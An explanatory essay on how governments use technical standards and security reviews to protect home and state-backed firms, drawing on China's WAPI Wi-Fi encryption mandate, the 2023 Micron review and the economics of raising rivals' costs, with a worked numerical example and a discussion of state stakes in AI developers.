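# Technical standards and security reviews used to protect state-backed companies

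## What standards and security reviews are, and when they become protectionist

Governments use technical standards and security reviews to keep dangerous or untrustworthy products off their markets. They can also use them to keep out foreign competitors without a tariff, under a justification that outsiders struggle to test. Two Chinese decisions drew suspicion of this kind of protectionism. In 2003 the government announced that all wireless networking equipment sold in China must use WAPI, a Chinese encryption standard that foreign makers could obtain only through Chinese firms. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, had failed a security review, and told operators of important networks to stop buying them.

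Governments are writing safety rules that determine which AI models a company may release or sell, and some of these governments are acquiring shares in domestic AI companies. Such a rule could protect the public, a developer in which the state has an interest, or both. Most of the terms needed to distinguish these cases come from trade law.

### Standards, technical regulations and conformity assessment

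A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the dimensions of a plug or the way a laptop and a router encrypt the data they exchange. Wi-Fi is based on the 802.11 family of standards, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, developed and lets anyone download for free. These standards are voluntary, but a laptop that didn't follow them would fail to connect to most of the world's routers.

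The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* governs the product rules that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may apply to each other's goods. It defines a technical regulation as a document that sets mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics or the way firms make it. A standard covers the same ground, but compliance is voluntary. A firm whose product does not meet a standard may lose some customers, but it can still sell the product, whereas a技术 regulation can shut it out of the country's market altogether. People also speak of a "mandatory standard", which in the WTO's terms is a technical regulation. For example, the two documents that China issued in May 2003 to introduce WAPI carried the numbers of national standards but were technical regulations under the WTO's definition.

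Conformity assessment is the process of establishing that a product meets the requirement. It includes sampling, testing, inspection, certification and approval. Even a neutral requirement can shut out foreign products at this stage if they face a longer queue, higher fees, or demands for design secrets irrelevant to the test. The WTO agreement requires members to process foreign products in an order no less favourable than domestic ones, keep fees equitable, ask only for the information they need, and protect its confidentiality.

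A more basic problem with the WAPI plan was that foreign firms would have needed potential competitors' approval for their equipment. They had to produce and sell it jointly with companies from a list of 24 Chinese firms, and according to the South China Morning Post's *Wapi standard applies to all companies*, the listed firms would also certify compliance.

### How a security review differs

In a security review, a government examines whether a product or supplier threatens national security, and can ban it or impose conditions. Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022) of China's Cybersecurity Review Measures, the rules behind the Micron decision, lists the factors reviewers consider. One is whether a product could let someone take control of critical information infrastructure, the Chinese legal term for networks and systems whose failure would harm national security or the public, such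 as those in telecoms, energy and finance. Reviewers also consider what would happen if supplies stopped, including for "political, diplomatic, and trade factors", and whether the supplier has obeyed Chinese law. The list ends with any other factor that could harm security. Unlike a technical standard, such as an encryption specification for routers, these criteria have no pass mark, and a firm cannot meet all of them through engineering. A memory chip maker, for example, cannot design a chip that prevents its home government from restricting exports.

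The reviewers are also supposed to judge each use separately. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explains that approval for use in a slightly sensitive factory would not clear the same hardware for the heart of the electric grid. This is a reasonable way to manage risk, but it means that a supplier cannot infer much from one approval, whether its own or a competitor's.

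Secrecy is another problem. The Chinese measures require the review office to notify "the party" of its conclusion in writing, but they define the parties as the network or platform operators, which excludes the supplier whose product is under review. No article requires the office to publish its findings. A supplier that thinks the reviewers are biased may complain to the review office itself or to another relevant department. Governments have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since publishing a flaw can help attackers and the evidence may come from spies. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the evidence is weak.

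### What makes a firm a state-backed champion

A state-backed champion is a firm that a government owns in part or whole, finances, or favours so that it has a strong domestic supplier. Recent American policy includes an example of each of these ties.

Shares are the most visible form of state backing. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, lists 29 deals since January 2025 in which the US government took direct ownership, including one for 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. That stake makes the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It does not give the government control, because it is passive and comes with no board seat or right to information (Fortune, 2026).

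Public money on favourable terms is another tie. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of such deals, describes a $500 million research award from the Commerce Department to SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum software company, in return for a minority stake and possible royalties. A government can also guarantee purchases or prices, which removes the risk that customers stay away. The US government holds 15 percent of MP Materials, which CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes as the country's only fully integrated producer of rare earths. It has also promised the company a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for ten years, if the investment newsletter moeonmargin has the terms right. Finally, a government can exert political direction with hardly any capital. In the steelmaker US Steel, the US government has a "golden share", a special share that lets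 it veto certain company decisions.

AI developers are acquiring the same kind of ties. A developer is state-linked if a government holds shares in it, or if it depends on government finance or direction. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a Chinese state fund that finances the country's biggest chipmakers was leading the first outside investment in DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The Wire China named a different state fund, one for AI, so the exact route of the money is uncertain. The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to The Information. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, took money from funds linked to the Beijing and Shanghai governments.

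The American case is less clear. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. In the preceding weeks, the government had asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of a model, GPT-5.6. It had also ordered OpenAI's rival Anthropic to keep its most advanced models away from foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to suspend access to them. The government lifted the curbs on Anthropic at the end of June. The article does not connect the restrictions with the talks about shares, and OpenAI came under pressure too. Still, if the report is right, the government was restricting the products of two competitors while discussing a stake in one of them.

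### Four motives for the same ban

Governments that bar a foreign product nearly always cite security, and sometimes security is the reason. The encryption in the original Wi-Fi standard had a severe design flaw, which became public in 2001, and most devices that relied on it had no secure upgrade. A government therefore had reason to distrust Wi-Fi in 2003, although the industry had announced a replacement by then. *China's WAPI Policy*, a 2005 legal analysis by Cromer, found it unclear whether the Chinese alternative, WAPI, was any safer.

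A ban can also be retaliation against another government. Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases* reports that the decision came during a dispute over chips, after Washington had restricted exports of chipmaking technology to China and moved to stop Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese competitor of Micron, from buying certain American components. Retaliation works by causing losses abroad, so any gain to a domestic firm is a by-product, and the ban would probably ease as the dispute does.

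Political control of information is a separate motive. A government that decides what its citizens may read has reason to bar a foreign search engine or chatbot whose owner will not filter the results, even if no domestic firm benefits. This motive explains little about restrictions on memory chips, but it could explain a great deal about restrictions on AI models, which produce text on any subject a user raises.

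The last motive is to protect a home firm. Officials seldom state this as the aim of a particular measure, so the evidence tends to be indirect. *Moderator's Remarks* (Eastwood, 2004) quotes Zhang Qi, a senior official in China's information industry ministry, who wanted home manufacturers to treat owning patents and taking the lead in industrial standards as "top priorities". The quotation shows an industrial policy that a standard like WAPI would fit well, but it does not show that the ministry chose WAPI for that reason. Eastwood was also speaking to an American standards conference at which several speakers represented the industry that WAPI threatened.

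In practice the motives mix. In a commentary on Micron summarised by DigiChina, the Chinese law professor Hong Yanqing wrote that repeated changes in American export rules had disrupted chip supplies. This can be read as a security argument, since an American supplier might have to cut China off, as a grievance about the rules, or as both. A ban on either ground would leave more of the market to Micron's competitors.

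A ban may also have no single motive, because the officials who agree on it can each want it for a different reason. China's internet regulator runs its reviews with twelve other agencies, including the ministry of state security, the economic planning commission, the ministry of commerce and the broadcasting regulator. Chinese companies face these reviews too. The first review China made public, in 2021, concerned DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that had just listed its shares in New York, and it led to a fine of about $1.2 billion.

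Official statements do little to settle whether a security review is protectionist, because each side would be expected to say the same thing whatever the facts were. The US Commerce Department said the claims about Micron had "no basis in fact", as Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023) reported. Experts quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* called the ban an individual case not aimed at any country.

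### Five questions for judging a case

Regulatory protectionism is the use of a rule to disadvantage foreign competitors more than its stated aim requires. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing officials' motives. It is more useful to look at how a government designed a measure and what the measure did. The WTO agreement similarly forbids technical regulations made "with a view to or with the effect of" creating unnecessary obstacles to trade.

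Five questions follow from this, and their answers do not add up to a score. The first four are based on duties in that agreement, and the fifth is based on economics.

1. Can a foreign firm comply on the same terms as a home firm? The terms include the price of access and the choice of examiner as well as the specification. Under WAPI, a foreign maker needed a licence from one of the listed Chinese firms, while Huawei, ZTE and other selected home manufacturers had the encryption algorithm directly. An origin-based exclusion, meaning a ban that applies because of a supplier's country or ownership whatever a test of the product shows, gives the foreign firm nothing to comply with. Such a ban may still be justified, but the justification has to rest on the supplier, since no fault in the product is needed to trigger it.

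2. Does the government publish the test and the findings? In Micron's case the regulator disclosed neither the risks it had found nor the products that had them. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of protectionism, for the reasons above. It becomes more telling when the government also refuses the intermediate options, such as showing the findings to the supplier in confidence or releasing a summary without the sensitive parts.

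3. Does the rule apply equally to home products with the same risk? WAPI did fairly well here. It bound Chinese manufacturers too, and the American government's letter of protest, which Rollins (2004), in *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi*, excerpts, complained of a burden on "both foreign and Chinese domestic suppliers". A rule can thus cover everyone and still fail the first question. With Micron the answer depends on which risk the regulator had in mind. A hidden flaw could occur in a Chinese chip as easily as in an American one. An American export ban would stop Micron's deliveries, but it could also hurt a Chinese maker that relies on American components.

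4. Was a less restrictive measure available? Cromer gives a good example. If China was right to insist on WAPI, the government could have licensed the technology itself, on equal terms, to any company that wanted to make equipment for the Chinese market. The encryption would have been identical. The detour through Chinese competitors therefore needs some explanation other than the strength of the encryption.

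5. Who gained, and could home firms supply the market? Every exclusion helps somebody, so a gain proves little by itself. Micron's main competitors included Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Kioxia of Japan, and a Chinese buyer that dropped Micron might simply have turned to one of them. Where home firms cannot yet make the product, a ban gives them no immediate sales and protection becomes a less likely explanation, unless the government is holding the market open until they can.

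## How a compliance rule can favour a home firm, and what state ownership adds

A home firm can gain from a rule that makes foreign competitors pay more to comply, even if they all stay in the market. They then sell less or charge more, which lets the home firm raise its own price or take some of their customers. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and they first studied it among private companies, with no foreign firms or state owners.

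### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is expensive, because the dominant firm has the most sales to lose money on, and it pays off only if the competitors leave. Raising competitors' costs works faster because they soon cut their output, which lets the dominant firm raise its price whether or not any of them leave. One way to do this is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

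The standard often raises the dominant firm's own costs. Salop and Scheffman show that the firm still profits if the price at which it can sell its existing output rises by more than its average cost, so it may have good reason to support the rule. The gain is largest when buyers have no good substitute and will pay the higher price rather than go without.

A rule can favour some firms even when it is identical for everyone. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* traces the idea to the economist Oliver Williamson's 1968 analysis of a wage agreement in American mining. The agreement covered the whole industry but raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for large ones, which relied on machinery.

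A foreign firm has an extra decision to make because it also sells in its own country. *Standards and protection* (Fischer and Serra, 2000) models a government that sets a minimum standard for a product made by one home firm and one foreign firm. The foreign firm can stop exporting, make all its output to the higher standard, or pay a fixed cost to produce two versions. Depending on that fixed cost and the size of the foreign market, the home firm lobbies either for the lowest standard that keeps the foreign firm out or for no standard at all. A stricter standard than necessary, or one that the foreign firm would meet anyway, would only add to the home firm's own costs.

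### A worked example

Suppose that one home firm and one foreign firm sell the same product, and that the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units they sell between them. The home firm's cost is $40 a unit and the foreign firm's is $30. Each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given, which economists call Cournot competition. A firm then earns most by producing half of what is left after it subtracts its own cost and the other firm's output from 100. Solving this for both firms at once gives:

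output = (100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) / 3

In this set-up, a firm's profit on each unit equals the number of units it sells, so its total profit is its output squared. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to buyers and what they pay, is half the square of total output.

Now the government introduces a safety rule that adds $1 to the home firm's unit cost and $15 to the foreign firm's. The gap might come from slower testing of imports, or from a licence that only foreign firms must get from a competitor, as under WAPI. The table compares this rule with a tariff of $15 a unit and with a ban on the foreign firm. It leaves out any safety benefit.

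| | No measure | Safety rule | Tariff of $15 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home output | 16.7 | 21 | 21.7 | 30 |
| Foreign output | 26.7 | 17 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Price ($) | 56.7 | 62 | 61.7 | 70 |
| Home profit ($) | 277.8 | 441 | 469.4 | 900 |
| Foreign profit ($) | 711.1 | 289 | 277.8 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus ($) | 938.9 | 722 | 734.7 | 450 |
| Tariff revenue ($) | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Total for the home country ($) | 1,216.7 | 1,163 | 1,454.2 | 1,350 |

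The safety rule raises the home firm's profit by $163.2, although the firm has to comply with it too. According to the output formula, the home firm gains whenever a rule adds more than twice as much to the foreign firm's unit cost as to its own. It would have gained from this rule as long as compliance added less than $7.50 to its own unit cost. Consumers lose $216.9.

A regulator that values home profit and consumer surplus equally sees a net loss of $53.7, so it rejects the rule unless the safety benefit is worth more than that, or about $1.41 per unit sold. If it values home profit at 1.2 times consumer surplus, a safety benefit of about $21 is enough. Above a weight of about 1.33 (216.9 divided by 163.2), it adopts the rule even with no safety benefit. Officials can therefore favour the home firm without inventing a danger, by acting on a real but small one that they would have ignored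 if the firm had stood to lose.

So far the regulator has ignored the foreign firm's profit, which falls by $422.1. Fischer and Serra call a standard protectionist if it is higher than the one the government would set if both firms were domestic. If the regulator in the example cared about both firms equally, it would adopt the rule only for a safety benefit of at least $475.8. Ignoring the foreign firm lowers that threshold to $53.7, and extra weight on home profit can lower it by at most another $53.7. The proportions depend on the numbers chosen, but the bias towards home firms exists without any state ownership. In Fischer and Serra's model too, a government that maximises national welfare always sets a protectionist standard when use of the product affects third parties, as pollution does.

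Fischer and Serra define protectionism more broadly than the legal scholar Alan Sykes (1999), who asks in *Regulatory Protectionism in the Law of International Trade* only whether a rule burdens foreign firms more than its aim requires. Strict emission limits for cars may cost foreign makers more, because they spread the expense over fewer cars. Sykes would still not call the limits protectionist if they applied to everyone and no gentler rule would clean the air equally well. In the example, a rule with a safety benefit of $100 and no gentler alternative is protectionist for Fischer and Serra but acceptable for Sykes. Sykes's test is easier to apply, since nobody has to guess what the government would have done if the foreign firm had been domestic.

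Under the ban, consumers lose more than half their surplus, but the home country as a whole is $133.3 better off than with no measure, because the home firm takes over a profitable market and nobody spends anything on compliance. Even a regulator that gave home profit a weight of only 0.8 would choose the ban without any security reason. The country gains only because the home firm is nearly as efficient as the foreign one. If the home firm's unit cost were $60 instead of $40, the ban would leave the country about $83 worse off. In an earlier version of the standards model, Fischer and Serra (1996), the government similarly behaves much as the home firm would like when there are no effects on third parties, though it chooses exclusion at a different point. None of these calculations includes retaliation by the foreign firm's government, which may be the best reason for caution.

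### Why governments use such a wasteful tool

The tariff protects the home firm slightly better than the safety rule does, and it brings the treasury $250. Under the rule the foreign firm spends $255 on compliance, and the treasury receives nothing.

Sykes illustrates this waste with a deliberately silly regulation. For every unit it sells, a foreign supplier must provide someone to sit on a flagpole for an hour and cluck like a chicken. If the hour's wage equals a tariff, the regulation raises the price of imports by the same amount and protects home firms equally. With the tariff, the government collects the money. With a quota, whoever holds the right to import earns it, and with a subsidy to home firms, consumers keep the benefit of the low import price. Under the flagpole rule, the money pays for work that is of no use to anyone. Unnecessary inspections and labels have the same effect.

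The tariff looks even better in the worked example than in Sykes's model. Sykes assumes a competitive world market, where home consumers bear the whole tariff and the importing country loses overall. In the example, the foreign firm has a large profit margin and absorbs $10 of the $15 tariff, so the home country gains $237.5 at the firm's expense.

Sykes acknowledges that some of the compliance spending may become profit for somebody. If the foreign firm paid its $255 to a separate testing company in the home country, and that company kept just over a fifth of it as profit, the country would break even on the rule without any safety benefit. A government can therefore gain more from compulsory testing or licensing by home companies than from a rule that only causes delay.

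Still, a government free to choose would nearly always prefer a tariff, a quota or a subsidy. Sykes argues that governments turn to regulation because they have agreed to limit these tools. WTO members have promised not to raise tariffs on many goods above a fixed ceiling, and they restrict quotas and subsidies that would defeat the promise. Home industries keep asking for protection, and officials who cannot raise a tariff may offer them a regulation instead. Staiger and Sykes (2009), in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which large countries have an incentive to impose discriminatory product standards on imports once an agreement limits what they can do at the border.

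The order in which governments wrote the trade rules fits this account. The 1947 trade agreement that preceded the WTO set tariff ceilings and required members to treat imports no worse than similar home products (national treatment). Some members negotiated a detailed code on standards, but not until the 1970s. This timing is only suggestive, because governments were also regulating many more products by then. Sykes also points out that regulators can burden foreign firms by accident because they don't know what compliance costs abroad.

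A regulation has a political advantage over a tariff because it can attract supporters who have no interest in protection. Bruce Yandle, an American economist, joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to fight the expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid that the council would get rid of those rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the closures remove their competition for a day. Yandle also gives the example of the London weavers, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the dimensions of London cloth.

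Yandle also thought that regulators try to limit their risk of making a mistake, the work of enforcement and the anger of legislators whose local industries suffer. A simple, uniform rule helps with mistakes and enforcement, and one that favours local industry helps with legislators. Cato Institute writers add that limits on tariffs have pushed producers into more alliances with sincere campaigners. Which sincere arguments succeed depends on who is in power, according to *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with long experience in the US government. National security is an obvious candidate for such an argument, since an official may honestly fear a foreign product while a home manufacturer wants that product's customers.

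### What ownership might add

When the state owns the home firm, the government is on both sides of Yandle's alliance. In the worked example, this would matter if it led the regulator to give more weight to the home firm's profit.

The simplest reason a government might favour a firm it owns is that it receives dividends, and some governments have relied on them heavily. Branstetter and Feenstra's *Trade and Foreign Direct Investment in China* reports that China's government still obtained about two thirds of its revenue from state firms in the 1990s. The motive is much weaker for a small stake. Suppose that a government owns 10 percent of the home firm, which pays out all its profit. For dividends alone to raise the weight the government gives the firm's profit from 1 to 1.33, it would have to value a dollar in the treasury as much as $4.30 in private hands. If it owned the whole firm, $1.33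 would be enough. The minority stakes that governments have been taking in AI developers are therefore unlikely to distort regulation through dividends alone.

Other motives don't weaken when the state's stake is smaller. An official who arranged a public investment may suffer if it fails, and a minister who has presented a firm as a national success will not want a foreign product to make it look bad. A government may also fear that losing the firm would mean losing a technology race, and so care more about the firm's survival than its profit. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes governments that use AI rules to promote their national interests in this kind of competition. But a government could feel this way about a private firm too. Public ownership may strengthen the attachment, or may only show that it already existed.

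There are also good reasons to doubt that ownership makes much difference. A private champion can lobby just as hard as a state-owned one, and it may be able to reward politicians with campaign contributions. Sykes's explanation of protectionism relies on well-organised industries and ambitious officials, and it holds even if every firm is private. A weak product also hurts a state owner. Its own ministries may have to use the product, and a firm protected from competition at home may fail abroad, which lowers the value of the state's shares. A state owner can also help its firm with capital, cheap loans or government orders, so it may have less need for a favourable regulation.

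The worked example assumes that state ownership raises the weight on home profit and calculates the consequences, so it does not prove that ownership has this effect.

### Evidence on state-owned firms

State-owned firms generally get special treatment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, promotes competitive neutrality, the principle that a firm's ownership should give it no advantage or disadvantage in the market. OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024) finds that state enterprises in industrial sectors receive relatively more support than their private competitors, pay lower risk premiums on their debt and benefit heavily from energy at below-market prices. It also finds that profitability tends to fall as the government's share of a firm rises, which weakens the dividend motive. These findings concern money and energy, so they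 don't show whether governments also bend product rules for the firms they subsidise. Some may do so, and others may not need to.

Branstetter and Feenstra come closer to measuring the weight. They used data from Chinese provinces for 1984 to 1995 to estimate how officials weighed the benefits of trade and foreign investment against the losses to state firms. If officials protect state firms, foreign companies should have a smaller market share in provinces where state firms have a larger one, after allowing for wages, tariffs and lasting differences between provinces. Branstetter and Feenstra estimated that consumer welfare counted for between one fifth and one twelfth as much as the output of state firms, rising to about one half in the later years. Even the later figure means that officials valued state firms' output about twice as highly as consumer welfare, which is well above 1.33,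 although the two models are too different for a direct comparison.

The estimate has some weaknesses as evidence about ownership. In 1995 state firms averaged 55.1 percent of spending in the interior provinces and multinationals 3.5 percent, compared with 20.2 and 14.4 percent on the coast. Foreign companies had other reasons to prefer the coast, and the adjustment for lasting differences may not capture all of them. The barriers were mostly export requirements, forced technology transfer and local surcharges, and few involved product standards. Branstetter and Feenstra contrast their result with earlier work on the United States, which found much less weight on special interests, but the two countries differed in many ways besides who owned their industries. The study also has no large private Chinese champions to compare with the state firms.

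In the trade war that began in 2018, China imposed both tariffs and informal barriers on American farm products. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Use of Unofficial Trade Barriers in the U.S.-China Trade War*, the informal barriers rose mainly for private importers and hardly changed for state-owned ones. The government also raised tariffs less on products where state firms had a larger market share. Since the importers were buying the same kinds of goods from the same country, this is fairly good evidence that officials spared state-owned firms. Chinese consumers were about $38 billion worse off in 2019 than in 2017, and the informal barriers caused over 90 percent of the loss. For the same fall in imports, these barriers cost about six times as much as tariffs, partly because they applied to some importers and not others. This supports Sykes's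 view that a tariff is the cheaper form of protection.

State ownership also lets a government restrict imports without any rule, by having its firms buy elsewhere. *Beyond Tariffs* (Benguria and Saffie, 2025) estimates that tariffs lowered American exports to China by 8 percent and that reduced buying by state-owned firms lowered them by a further 4 percent. The firms' cuts were concentrated in farm goods and industrial supplies, and in industries in Republican-voting regions, which looks more like retaliation than an attempt to protect Chinese producers.

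State firms sometimes behave like private ones. *The Limits of Liberalization* examines Chinese imports from 1993 to 2012, a period that includes China's entry into the WTO. In most industries, state-owned importers behaved as commercially as private ones. But where goods targeted by industrial policy made up a large share of trade, tariff cuts had no effect on what state firms bought. This suggests that ownership matters most in sectors the government already considers strategic, and that an average across the whole economy could hide the effect.

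The most direct evidence on regulators comes from telecoms in the European Union. A new phone company has to pay the established one to connect calls to the established company's customers, and a regulator sets the charge. Public ownership of the established company was associated with higher charges, but the effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government. This suggests that the influence of ownership depends on how easily the government can influence the official who sets the rule. The charges applied to both domestic and foreign entrants, so this is evidence of favouritism towards a state-owned firm rather than of protectionism.

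## China's mandatory wireless security standard, WAPI

China's Ministry of Information Industry was dealing with a real technical problem when it launched WAPI, but no independent regulator was involved. The ministry published its plan for a wireless standard in June 2001. Two months later, it set up the group that wrote the standard, and it appointed two of its own officials as liaisons. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008), a case study that draws on interviews with Chinese officials and telecoms experts, reports that the group had 26 places. Its members included state-controlled research institutes and the manufacturers Founder, Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign competitors later had to seek a licence from a set of firms that included Huawei and Lenovo.

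### Why early Wi-Fi was insecure

Anyone within range of a wireless network can record its signals, so privacy depends on encryption. The first Wi-Fi products used a scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), in which everyone on a network shared one secret key, often only 40 bits long. WEP combined this key with an unencrypted 24-bit number sent with each packet of data to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it used to encrypt the packet. An eavesdropper who captured two packets encrypted with the same stream could learn something about their contents. A 24-bit number has only about 16.8 million values, and at the 11 megabits a second of early Wi-Fi, a busy access point (the device that connects laptops to the wired network) would have to start reusing them after about five hours. In 2001 cryptographers showed that some of these numbers also revealed parts of the key, and free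 software soon let eavesdroppers recover it.

The industry replaced WEP in two stages. In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade association that certifies Wi-Fi products, introduced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), which changed the key for every packet but kept WEP's cipher so that older equipment could run it. The full replacement, 802.11i, used a much stronger cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned to publish 802.11i in early 2004 but didn't approve it until that summer, and the Wi-Fi Alliance (2004) announced the first certified products on 1 September. WPA, the interim measure, was therefore the only finished alternative to WAPI when China's final deadline arrived on 1 June 2004.

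### How WAPI works

WAPI stands for WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure, and a WLAN is a wireless local area network. In its full form, a laptop joins a network as follows:

1. The laptop sends the access point its certificate, a digital document that ties the laptop's identity to a public key.
2. The access point adds its own certificate and forwards both to an authentication server that both devices trust.
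3. The server checks the two certificates and returns a signed verdict on each. The access point passes the verdicts to the laptop, and either device can break off if the other has failed.
4. The laptop and the access point each contribute a random secret and derive a fresh session key from the two. The checks and the key agreement use elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that works with short keys.
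5. The two devices encrypt their traffic with a block cipher called SMS4 (now SM4), which scrambles data 128 bits at a time in 32 rounds, using a 128-bit key.

802.11i does much the same job but divides the steps differently among the devices. In a company network, the laptop and the authentication server prove their identities to each other with passwords or certificates, whichever the company chooses. The server then gives the access point a key. The laptop and the access point exchange four messages to confirm that they both hold the key, then encrypt their traffic with AES. The laptop trusts the access point because it has the right key, so the access point doesn't need its own certificate.

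### Was WAPI more secure?

As specified, WAPI was clearly better than WEP. Gao also calls it more advanced than WPA and AES, because they use symmetric cryptography, in which both sides hold the same key, whereas WAPI uses elliptic curves. This compares different parts of the two systems. WAPI uses elliptic curves to check identities and agree on keys, but it encrypts the data with a symmetric cipher, just as 802.11i does. 802.11i also supports certificates for companies that want them.

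The case for WAPI was stronger on access points. Each access point has its own certificate, so a laptop can check directly which one it is talking to instead of inferring this from a key that the server has passed on. That is a reasonable design choice, but 802.11i also stops an impostor that cannot get the key from the server. The Chinese standards group also claimed that 802.11i still depended on Wi-Fi's old algorithm, but this was true only of an optional mode for older equipment.

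The bigger difficulty in 2003 was that outsiders couldn't check SMS4, because China treated it as a state secret. Cryptographers generally distrust secret ciphers because they gain confidence in a design when public attempts to break it fail. AES had withstood several years of such attempts before the US government adopted it in 2001. As late as June 2006, the cryptographer David Wagner, whom RL "Bob" (2006) quotes on a cryptography mailing list, objected that WAPI's specification was confidential and its cipher secret and patented. Marcos el Ruptor (2006), in *Chinese WAPI protocol?*, corrected this the same day, noting that China had declassified the cipher that January and that the specification was online.

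SMS4 has held up well since then. The best published attacks break only 22 of its 32 rounds, and it became part of an international encryption standard in 2021. The fear that it contained a deliberate weakness therefore looks unfounded, although nobody outside China could have known that when the ban began. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in 802.11i that let attackers trick devices into reusing a key, and manufacturers had to issue patches. On this evidence, WAPI was a respectable alternative to 802.11i, but there is little reason to think it was more secure.

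### How the rule excluded foreign makers

China published the two WAPI standards on 12 May 2003. In July the ministry announced that the country would refuse Wi-Fi, and on 26 November two other agencies issued a ban, starting 1 December, on the production, import and sale of wireless equipment that didn't comply. Most accounts agree on the December date, but edu.cn's *China, Wi-Fi fight for WLAN standard* (2004) gives 1 February 2004. Products that firms had made, imported or contracted to sell before December could stay on the market until 1 June 2004. From that date equipment would also need a compulsory certificate.

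The list of Chinese firms holding the licences that foreign manufacturers depended on grew from 11 to 24, which is why sources give different numbers. ARN's *Controversy over Chinese WLAN standard deepens* gave the original 11. *China grants WLAN technology rights to more companies* (Lemon and Lee, 2004) reported on 6 January 2004 that the State Encryption Management Committee had added nine more, and by 5 February edu.cn counted 24. Gao's study gives 11 and includes Founder, but Founder isn't among the 11 that Lemon and Lee name. It probably joined later, since it had certified WAPI products by April.

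The longer list gave foreign firms more partners to choose from, but they still depended on a Chinese partner. Li Jie, a spokeswoman for the encryption committee, told Lemon and Lee that Chinese firms received the technology free, while foreign firms would have to pay their Chinese partners to build it into their products. No Chinese firm had to accept a foreign partner or keep its price reasonable. Li conceded that users would pay more but called this "acceptable" given the added safety.

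Foreign firms worried more about disclosing secrets than about paying fees. The Chinese partner needed a wireless chip's technical details to add the cipher to it, and several of the licensed firms made competing equipment. The head of Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, told Reuters in January 2004 that the company might not enter the Chinese market on those terms because of the risk to its intellectual property.

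Li also said that existing regulations barred foreign companies from the commercial encryption technology used in China. The exclusion therefore followed from a general rule, and officials may not have designed it to hurt Wi-Fi makers. But they chose to require a secret cipher in ordinary consumer products, where a public one such as AES would have avoided the problem.

The rule favoured Chinese companies in general, whether or not the state owned them. Any Chinese company approved to make commercial encryption products could apply for a licence. Those that received one included Legend, as Lenovo was then called, which belonged largely to the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Huawei, which describes itself as owned by its employees. Companies in the group that wrote the standard had a head start.

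### Why China suspended the ban

The first objections were about compatibility. In November 2003 a senior IEEE official wrote to the Chinese authorities that the rule would "limit choice and increase costs to users", as quoted in Internet News' *New China Security Fragments Wi-Fi Future*. The official admitted that Wi-Fi's security needed improvement and, according to Gao, offered to incorporate WAPI into 802.11i. The two sides didn't pursue this, and in early 2004 China and the Wi-Fi Alliance blamed each other for the split.

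The chipmakers refused to comply. Broadcom said in late January that it had no plans to use the Chinese encryption. *Breaking Down Trade Barriers* (Updegrove, 2004) reports that Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each announced that it would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May. Intel had tried to negotiate, but an official at the Chinese ministry confirmed to Gao that the Chinese side had asked for higher royalties than Intel would pay. At least one Western firm, the wireless security start-up Red-M, planned to announce that it complied with WAPI, according to Light Reading's *Red-M Gets WAPI Happy*.

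Meanwhile, American trade associations took the matter to their government. In early March, the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers. Rollins, who worked for one of the associations, called this step unprecedented. The three officials argued that China would be the only country to require a specific encryption standard for general consumer use, and that forcing foreign firms into joint ventures and technology transfer appeared to break its WTO commitments. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations read the letter as an implicit threat to bring a WTO case. Vice President Dick Cheney raised WAPI with Chinese officials in April.

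The two governments settled the dispute on 21 April at a meeting of their joint trade commission in Washington. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), China promised to suspend the compulsory WAPI standard indefinitely, revise it after hearing from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies on wireless encryption.

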